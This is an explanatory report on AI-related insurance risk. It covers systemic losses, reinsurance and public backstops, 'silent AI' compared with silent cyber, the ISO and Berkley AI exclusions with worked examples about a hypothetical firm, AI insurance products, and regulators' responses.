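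Specialists at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter doubt that AI creates a new kind of catastrophe. They told a meeting of actuaries in Toronto that AI alone doesn't create the single points of failure that usually concern catastrophe modellers, according to Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*. They still expect AI to make cyber events more frequent and more severe. On that view, an insurer should adjust its existing models of cloud outages and mass attacks before building a separate AI model.

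The best test so far was a faulty CrowdStrike update that disabled about 8.5 million computers around the world in July 2024, though it did not involve AI. Trout and colleagues put the US losses at tens of billions of dollars, but CyberCube estimated soon after the outage that insurers would pay between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Even if the total loss had been only $10 billion, that would be at most 15% of it. Many companies had no cyber insurance, and others restored their systems before their policy's waiting period ended.

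That outcome is reassuring about outages but less so about wrong answers. People notice when a computer stops working, but a model that gives slightly wrong advice can stay in use for months, and the backup doesn't help if nobody knows the first model is wrong. A professional liability policy also has no waiting period to filter out the resulting claims.

In 2017, a single piece of malware, NotPetya, also led to claims on unexpected kinds of policies as it spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Property Claim Services estimates that insurers paid about $3 billion, mostly under policies not designed for cyber attacks, such as property insurance. An insurer that had added up only its cyber policies would have missed most of its exposure.

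### Who would pay for the largest losses?

An insurer can reduce its exposure by setting a lower limit for widespread events. If each of the 1,000 firms could claim only €200,000 after a failure that affected many companies, the insurer's worst year would cost €200 million instead of €1 billion. Each firm would then bear the other €800,000 itself, while the same failure might also be hurting its customers and its bank. Trout and colleagues report that AI insurers currently rely on low limits, in the tens of millions of dollars, and on exclusions for large failures at model developers.

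Reinsurance spreads the loss among more companies. Cyber insurers already pass on about half their premiums to reinsurers, according to Trout and colleagues. But reinsurance works best when disasters are local. A reinsurer can balance earthquakes in Japan against hurricanes in Florida, but a faulty AI model could lead to claims from the reinsurer's clients in both places on the same day.

Insurers could also sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest in normal years and lose their money if a specified disaster happens. This would bring in investors with far more money than the insurance industry. But the bond needs a clear definition of the disaster, and investors may hesitate if an AI catastrophe would also crash the technology shares they own.

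Other remedies are meant to stop the loss from spreading. Trout and colleagues suggest systems that redirect work when a model fails, "firewalls" against malicious instructions passing between agents, and circuit breakers that slow agents down across many companies. The Zurich researchers recommend that companies test whether they can override AI decisions, switch systems or keep critical work going without AI. Such tests would have helped the retailer whose warehouses had to return to paper.

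Both groups look to governments to help cover the largest losses. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that. The Zurich researchers say that insurance can't absorb every systemic loss and that especially large ones may need public-private schemes like those for terrorism and natural disasters. They also suggest treating rising premiums, lower coverage limits and new exclusions as early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable, though insurers' prices also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

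*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a layered federal scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which has governed US nuclear liability since 1957. Each nuclear site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute to a second layer, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides what to do. An AI version could make model developers contribute to the second layer, so that the companies creating the shared risk would pay before taxpayers did.

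If the government promises to pay for the worst losses, developers and insurers have less reason to prevent them, particularly if they pay too little for that guarantee. But if the government waits until after a disaster to set up a scheme, cover may vanish while politicians negotiate. CSIS proposes a compromise in which Congress would prepare the scheme now but introduce it in stages, after a public database of AI incidents has begun to supply the figures needed for pricing.

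Somebody would also have to decide whether a disaster qualified. Under the US terrorism scheme, the government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies an act of terrorism, and no secretary certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. The decision would be harder under an AI scheme, because thousands of claims for bad advice, faulty products and lost data might be one event or many, and telling which would require records that most insurers don't yet keep.

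## Are insurers excluding AI, staying silent or covering it expressly?

An insurer that can't add up its exposure to AI can still limit it by changing its policy wording. It can exclude AI losses or expressly cover certain ones. If it does neither, the policy may cover an AI loss like any other. The industry calls this possible cover "silent AI". According to CSIS, AIUC estimated in July 2026 that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover that nobody had priced.

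The term comes from "silent cyber", the possible cover for cyber attacks that insurers found in their ordinary property and liability policies during the 2010s.

### What happened with cyber

The best-known disputes followed the NotPetya cyberattack of June 2017. Merck, a US drug maker, estimated its losses at about $1.4 billion, and Mondelez, a US food company, estimated more than $100 million. Both claimed on their property policies, and their insurers refused to pay.

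In both cases, the insurers mainly argued that the Russian military had launched NotPetya, so the policies' exclusion for hostile or warlike action applied. Mondelez's policy expressly covered damage to data and software from malicious code, although Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* (2026), like most industry accounts, describes both cases as disputes over silent policies.

Mondelez sued its insurer, Zurich, in 2018, and they settled in 2022 without publishing the terms. In Merck's case, a New Jersey judge ruled in December 2021 that the exclusion applied only to traditional warfare. The judge noted that insurers had known for years about cyber attacks by governments but had not changed the wording. An appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case. Insurers can't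 rely on courts to apply an old exclusion to a new kind of loss.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, consulted on silent cyber in November 2016, before the NotPetya attack. It published its expectations in July 2017, about a week after the attack, and in January 2019 told insurers they had made too little progress.

In a July 2019 bulletin, Lloyd's then required every policy in its market either to exclude cyber losses or to cover them expressly, as Regulation Tomorrow explains. The rule applied from January 2020 to policies covering damage to the customer's own property, and later to liability insurance and to treaty reinsurance, which covers an insurer's whole portfolio of policies. Lloyd's let insurers choose between the two options, and many excluded cyber losses from their ordinary policies and left them to the separate cyber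 insurance market.

### Why AI is harder to separate

Swiss Re's *AI* drew lessons from silent cyber in 2024. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, sees the same pattern repeating faster. The parallel holds for the starting point, because insurers again have policies that may cover a risk they didn't consider when they set the premium, and they have few past losses to price it from.

The comparison with cyber is weaker for exclusions. A cyber loss usually starts with a distinct event, such as a break-in or a system failure, which an exclusion can describe. "You could wall that off," Bill Pieroni of the technology company DXC said about cyber in Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026). AI's output becomes part of a company's everyday work, including giving advice and hiring people. If Tarnwick's insurer excludes cyber attacks from its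 professional liability policy, the policy still covers bad warehouse layouts. But if Tarnwick's planners use an AI tool for every layout, an AI exclusion may leave very little covered.

Many businesses also have no replacement cover to buy. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, notes that companies could buy standalone cyber insurance when US insurers removed cyber cover from their standard liability policies. But in a review, the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found no state-licensed insurer offering building contractors a standalone AI policy.

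AI also differs from cyber in its timing. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to grow from a niche product in the late 1990s into a major line, according to CSIS, while companies are adopting AI much faster. Insurers learned a lot from one cyberattack in 2017, but Insurance Insider's sources expect silent AI losses to build up gradually. They may be right about most liability claims, though a fault in a model that many companies use could still cause sudden losses.

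Even the cyber market's success is open to dispute. CSIS discusses research by the academics Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and may have financed ransomware gangs by reimbursing ransoms. This suggests that a large AI insurance market could develop without making AI safer.

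### The standard American exclusions

Most US liability insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. In July 2025 ISO published optional exclusions for generative AI, for use from January 2026. Each is an endorsement, a document an insurer can attach to a policy to change its terms.

ISO's general liability policy has two main parts. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, wrongful detention and some copyright infringement in advertisements. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from a trade association of US insurance agents, describes three of the forms:

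| Form | Policy it changes | Cover it removes for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Completed operations" means work that a contractor has finished, such as wiring that starts a fire a year later. An ordinary general liability policy usually covers both products and completed operations, so CG 40 47 removes both where generative AI is involved. CG 35 08 is for businesses that buy that cover separately.

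All three forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images, audio, video or code. A system that can do this meets the definition whatever the company uses it for. If Tarnwick uses a language model only to sort warranty claims into "pay" and "reject", the model still counts as generative AI.

The truck crash in Allianz's report is a less clear case. A driver-assist system learns from data, and an insurer might call its warning a "response". But a court that reads exclusions narrowly would probably hesitate to call a blind-spot detector generative AI, so a general liability policy might still cover the crash even if it includes CG 40 47.

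A British underwriter told Insurance Insider that the US exclusions deal with chatbots and generative AI but don't effectively apply to AI agents. However, the exclusions do seem to apply to many agents, because many run on language models, which fit ISO's definition whether they write an answer or place an order. Still, ISO evidently sees some room for doubt, since it confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting separate exclusions for agents, according to CSIS.

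The harm also only needs to "arise out of" generative AI, and many US courts accept a fairly distant causal connection when a policy uses that phrase. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage told Rosanes that a contractor could lose cover after using AI for a single estimate or design decision, if that work contributed to a later claim. Even a small contribution could be enough, but there would have to be one, so a contractor who used a chatbot only to write the invoice shouldn't lose cover for a collapsed wall.

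### One chatbot, three policies

Tarnwick's American subsidiary runs a language-model chatbot that answers questions about its forklifts. A customer's mechanic asks how to secure a raised mast before working under it. The chatbot gives the steps in the wrong order, and the mast drops and crushes the mechanic's hand. When the customer later asks about the accident, the chatbot falsely says the mechanic has a history of safety violations.

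The mechanic sues Tarnwick for the injury and for defamation. A jury awards $600,000 for the first and $100,000 for the second, and the defence costs $150,000. Assume that the general liability policy includes product claims, has no deductible and would otherwise cover everything:

| Tarnwick's policy | Insurer pays for the injury | Insurer pays for the defamation | Insurer pays for the defence | Tarnwick pays |
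|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI exclusion | $600,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 | Nothing |
| With CG 40 48 | $600,000 | Nothing | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| With CG 40 47 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | $850,000 |

With CG 40 48, the insurer still pays the whole cost of the defence because the policy covers the injury claim. With CG 40 47, the insurer could still have to provide a defence if the mechanic amended the complaint to add an allegation that the mast's safety lock was defective. That claim might have nothing to do with AI, in which case the insurer would normally have to defend the entire suit.

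A claimant who wants to be paid by the insurer therefore has a reason to emphasise the lock and play down the chatbot, and so does Tarnwick when it reports the claim. An exclusion makes insurers look harder for AI's part in a loss, but it also gives everyone else a reason not to mention AI in the claim file.

A larger claim may be only partly covered. Companies often buy umbrella or excess policies, which pay once a loss exceeds the limit of the policy beneath. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions that insurers filed in early 2026 were for these upper layers, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, which reports data from the filings analyst Insuraviews. Suppose Tarnwick has a $2 million general liability policy without an AI exclusion and a $10 million excess policy with one. If the mechanic had died and the family won $5 million, the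 general liability insurer would pay $2 million and Tarnwick would pay the remaining $3 million itself, even though it had bought $12 million of cover.

### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

The US insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for D&O and professional liability policies. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* gives the exclusion's title as "Artificial Intelligence Exclusion (Absolute)". The exclusion applies to any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That includes generative AI, but also sales forecasting software, fraud detectors and most spam filters.

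The exclusion covers any "actual or alleged" use of AI by any person or entity, so the AI needn't belong to the policyholder. CSIS points out that a claimant's accusation could be enough to trigger the exclusion, however weak the evidence.

Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, presented a full specimen of an absolute exclusion to the Lloyd's Market Association in April. The slides don't attribute it, but its opening and its definition of AI match Berkley's. Several of its clauses would apply to disputes of the kind that D&O and professional liability insurers already face:

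| What the specimen excludes | A dispute it could affect |
|---|---|
| Statements about the company's AI or its plans for AI | An AI-washing suit like the one against GitLab |
| Assessments of the threat that AI poses to the business, including from competitors | Suits like those against ZoomInfo and Reddit |
| Failure to detect content that somebody else made with AI | A suit against directors after a deepfake fraud like Arup's |
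| Promises made by a chatbot | A claim like the passenger's against Air Canada |
| Inadequate training or policies on AI | A negligence claim against a law firm over invented citations |

A D&O policy with this exclusion would still cover many suits, but it would cover few of the AI-related suits that investors now bring. ZoomInfo's investors, for example, complain about competition from other companies' AI. For a company in that position, the exclusion could remove the cover it is most likely to need.

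Lawyers for policyholders, including those at Jones Day, argue that courts should read such wording narrowly, as one court did with the exclusion in Wynndalco's policy. A narrow reading should help a company whose use of AI was incidental, or one like Endava, whose investors complain about its accounting. It would help less in a pure AI-washing suit, because the specimen wording explicitly mentions statements about AI.

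A company can also negotiate before it buys. Jones Day suggests asking the insurer to delete phrases such as "arising out of", define "use", and exempt incidental AI or ordinary negligence. A large company has a fair chance of getting such changes if several insurers are competing for its business, but a small contractor probably has to accept the standard wording or find another insurer.

### How many policies exclude AI?

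US insurers usually have to file new policy forms with state regulators before using them, so the forms they may use are on public record. Trades Coverage found 4,078 filing records for generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, according to Rosanes. Of those, 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025, and every state except Minnesota had at least one.

These figures count state-level records, not insurers, and one insurer can produce dozens of records by filing the same form in many states. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, filed AI exclusions in 2026. If 60 insurers had made all the filings, each would account for about 68 records on average. Big “I” reports that seven insurers made more than 60% of the filings early in the year, with Liberty Mutual and AXA together making almost 28%.

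Regulators have rarely objected, although the published approval rates look contradictory. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a finding by The Information, a technology publication, that states had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. Insuraviews put approvals at just over 41% and outright rejections below 1%. Most of the remaining filings were presumably pending or had some other status. This works out to an approval rate of about 98% among filings that were either approved or rejected.

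Big “I” reports that when regulators did object, their reasons included overly broad wording, a missing or inadequate definition of generative AI, and conflicts with state AI laws. They also resisted language that removed the insurer's duty to defend the policyholder. So regulators have asked some insurers to write better exclusions, but have rarely stopped an insurer from excluding AI.

Insurers don't always attach the exclusions they have permission to use. An insurer may file a form so that it's available later, or to use only on customers it considers risky. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion, according to CSIS. In June 2026, Insurance Insider's sources said they didn't often see AI exclusions in use in the US, partly because insurers were competing hard for liability business and didn't want to offer less cover than their rivals. The London market had not followed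 the American filings.

Forecasts that insurers will quickly adopt AI exclusions deserve caution. George Lewin-Smith, who co-founded the AI insurer Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would use ISO's exclusions immediately, but exclusions create demand for Testudo's product. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at Verisk, said he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. In the same article, the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them.

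Sources also disagree about how much AI cover companies have already lost. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, November 2026) reports the view of Erin Kenneally, whose new company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI. She thinks insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding it, and that many companies have lost AI cover without knowing. Risk & Insurance says that most AI losses are already covered and that professional liability, cyber and D&O policies have no AI exclusions. That last claim is too sweeping, since Berkley wrote its exclusion for two of those lines. Kenneally's claim may be true of many companies, but nobody appears to have counted the policies that carry an exclusion. Filings can't supply that number, and they omit surplus lines insurers, which sell unusual cover and generally don't have to file their forms.

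### Cover that disappears piece by piece

Policyholders' lawyers object to how insurers are removing cover as well as how much. Buyers can at least see an explicit exclusion, but Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns of "quiet" erosion through revised definitions, application questions and narrower interpretations, which a company may discover only when it makes a claim.

Sub-limits can have a similar effect to exclusions. If Tarnwick's €10 million cyber policy pays no more than €500,000 for AI losses, the insurer can truthfully say it covers AI, but the policy would leave at least €5.5 million of a €6 million AI loss uncovered.

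The changes can also leave gaps in a company's cover, because different insurers revise different policies without consulting one another. Suppose an AI hiring tool rejects older applicants and leaks their medical records. The cyber insurer might cover the leak but not the discrimination. The employment practices insurer might exclude decisions made by AI, and the D&O policy might have an absolute exclusion that applies to any later shareholder suit. The company would then have no cover for the discrimination claims or the shareholder suit, though each insurer may have a sensible reason for its wording.

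Some gaps in cover existed before insurers began excluding AI. A report by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurer Armilla describes a customer service chatbot that promises warranties the company never offered. Captive International's *Lockton Re warns that AI is reshaping insured risks* explains that there was no hacker or system breach to trigger a cyber policy, and that the loss might not meet the usual triggers for liability cover either. The company's ordinary policies may never have covered mistaken promises, no matter who made them.

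A company needs only one policy to cover each loss, so a count of exclusions can exaggerate the gaps in its cover. According to CSIS, a table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, compares 14 AI risks with eight lines of insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations "excluded". If exactly one line fully covered each risk, 98 combinations would be marked "excluded", yet the company would have no gap. The gaps are the risks that no line covers, and CSIS says there are some.

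Chubb acknowledges that wordings "vary considerably" across the market. It advises buyers to check whether an AI error counts as a professional service, and whether a failure by an AI supplier counts as a failure by an outsourced provider. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, has argued more strongly for policyholders, saying a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

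### "We never priced this risk"

Insurers reply that they never agreed to take on AI. Lam told Jergler that the technology creates exposures "that were never contemplated before", and that an insurer has to be willing to accept a risk for the premium it collects. Lam argued that some underwriters might refuse to insure the customer at all if they couldn't exclude AI. According to CSIS, Lockton Re found that general liability insurers don't currently model or price AI risks, which supports the factual part of the insurers' reply.

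That is a good argument where AI creates a new kind of loss or makes thousands of customers claim at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI vision system that approves a whole defective production run, when a human inspector might have missed a single faulty unit. A premium based on occasional human mistakes would be too low to cover that loss.

It is much weaker where AI takes over a job that people already did badly. Suppose Tarnwick's planners used to make ten mistakes a year, at €60,000 each after the deductible, and its professional liability premium included €600,000 for them. Tarnwick then adopts an AI tool that makes only five. The insurer's expected payments fall to €300,000 without an AI exclusion and to zero with one. If the premium stays the same, the exclusion leaves Tarnwick paying €600,000 towards mistakes that are no longer insured.

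The insurer in this example priced in the risk of bad layouts, even if it may not have considered AI as a cause. A fair exclusion would come with a lower premium or apply only to losses that a human planner could not have caused. The second kind would be difficult to write, and proving that it applied would be harder. The claims handler would also have to work out, once again, what would have happened without the AI.

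### AI cover on sale

Express AI cover comes both as separate policies and as wording added to existing ones. The products differ most in the trigger, which is the event that makes the insurer pay:

| Provider | What triggers payment, or what the policy covers | Limits and restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | The AI performs below an agreed accuracy level or above an agreed error rate | Munich Re evaluates the system first |
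| Armilla | Poor performance, hallucinations, other inaccuracies and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
| Testudo | Somebody brings a claim over generative AI output, including for injury, defamation or copyright infringement | Excludes developers, and companies that customise foundation models into specific systems |
| AIUC | Losses from AI agents | Up to $50 million |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and violations of the EU's AI Act, as an addition to a cyber policy | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |
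| CFC | Explicit AI wording across seven existing product lines | Depends on the policy |

Most of these details come from CSIS, but the information on whom Testudo insures comes from Big "I". PYMNTS names Corgi, Embroker and Mayflower Specialty as other sellers. It reports limits from $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand.

The restrictions leave many ordinary businesses with fewer choices than appear in the table. AXA XL's wording doesn't help a company that only uses ChatGPT. Testudo targets roughly the customers AXA XL leaves out, companies that use another company's generative AI in their operations. A company that heavily modifies a bought model could fall outside Testudo's cover too.

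Munich Re has sold its AI performance cover since 2018. Unlike liability insurance, it pays when a tool makes more errors than its seller guaranteed, and nobody has to sue or prove negligence. Suppose a software company guarantees that its warehouse planning tool will get no more than 2% of layouts wrong, and Munich Re agrees to pay €10,000 for each error above that rate. If the tool gets 35 of 1,000 layouts wrong, 15 are above the threshold and Munich Re pays €150,000. If it gets only ten wrong but one of those errors injures a worker, the performance cover pays nothing and the company needs liability insurance.

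To set a premium, the insurer has to know the tool's true error rate, which requires a lot of testing. If the tool gets 2% of 500 test layouts wrong, the usual 95% range for its real error rate runs from about 0.8% to 3.2%. With 5,000 layouts, the range narrows to between 1.6% and 2.4%. The tests must also resemble the customer's real work, and a major update to the model can make them obsolete.

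Other insurers ask for less. Testudo says its policy won't involve invasive, time-consuming audits. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a customer governs its AI, according to CSIS, while AIUC certifies agents as well as insuring them. A questionnaire is cheaper than testing and can show whether a company checks its AI's work, but not how often the AI is wrong.

There appears to be no public record of a claim paid under any of these AI products. Insurers often keep settlements private, so some may have paid several claims. Until they publish results, buyers can't know how insurers interpret terms such as "hallucination" or "underperformance" when they decide claims.

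Demand is also uncertain. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies, more than 90% said they needed AI cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Those answers don't commit them to buying it, and Risk & Insurance reports that demand hasn't caught up with supply because large losses haven't yet appeared. Pieroni expects standalone AI insurance to reach $1 billion in annual premiums by 2029, about a sixteenth of today's cyber premiums. If that forecast is right, ordinary policies will still carry most of the risk.

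### What regulators have asked for

No major regulator appears to have required insurers to choose between excluding and covering AI, as Lloyd's did for cyber in 2019. David Powell of the Lloyd's Market Association told Insurance Insider that the association was waiting for the market to ask for AI wordings. US state regulators decide whether insurers may use proposed exclusions, but generally let them stay silent on AI. The model bulletin on AI that the regulators' national association adopted in 2023 concerns insurers' own use of AI.

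Australia's financial supervisor, APRA, went a little further on 30 April 2026, when it wrote to all the banks, insurers and pension fund trustees it regulates after reviewing selected firms in late 2025. According to Regulation Tomorrow, APRA used the letter to remind insurers to deal with AI exposures in their insurance portfolios as well as within their own organisations. APRA had found unclear responsibility for AI systems, weak monitoring once they were in use, and security practices that struggled to keep up. It expects boards to understand AI well enough to challenge managers, and has threatened stronger supervision and, where appropriate, enforcement.

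Most of those findings concern how firms run their own AI, and Regulation Tomorrow doesn't mention any order to rewrite insurance policies. A second Australian regulator, ASIC, wrote to licensed financial firms on 8 May about strengthening their defences against AI-assisted cyber attacks. Stronger defences could eventually reduce claims, but the letter doesn't clarify what existing insurance covers.

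China has directly encouraged insurance cover for AI risks. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines that name AI as a priority for specialised insurance, according to CSIS, and the state-controlled insurer PICC has tested a policy for copyright and reputational claims over AI-generated content.

A rule like the Lloyd's one would spare companies some surprises, but it could also reduce their cover. An insurer that has to decide whether to cover AI before it can price the risk may well exclude it. Lloyd's insurers could direct customers to an established cyber product, but the AI insurance market is still small and its products don't suit every business.

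Allianz doesn't appear to have published a position on AI exclusions, and CSIS doesn't name it among the insurers filing them. Allianz says the November report explains how businesses can "transfer" AI risks, which usually means insuring them, and Allianz Commercial had already suggested that cyber policies might expand to cover deepfakes. Both mildly suggest that it prefers to offer cover. But an insurer that believes its existing policies contain large hidden losses also has a reason to exclude some of them. Many European companies renew their insurance on 1 January, six weeks after Allianz Commercial published the warning, so its customers may learn its position from their new policies.
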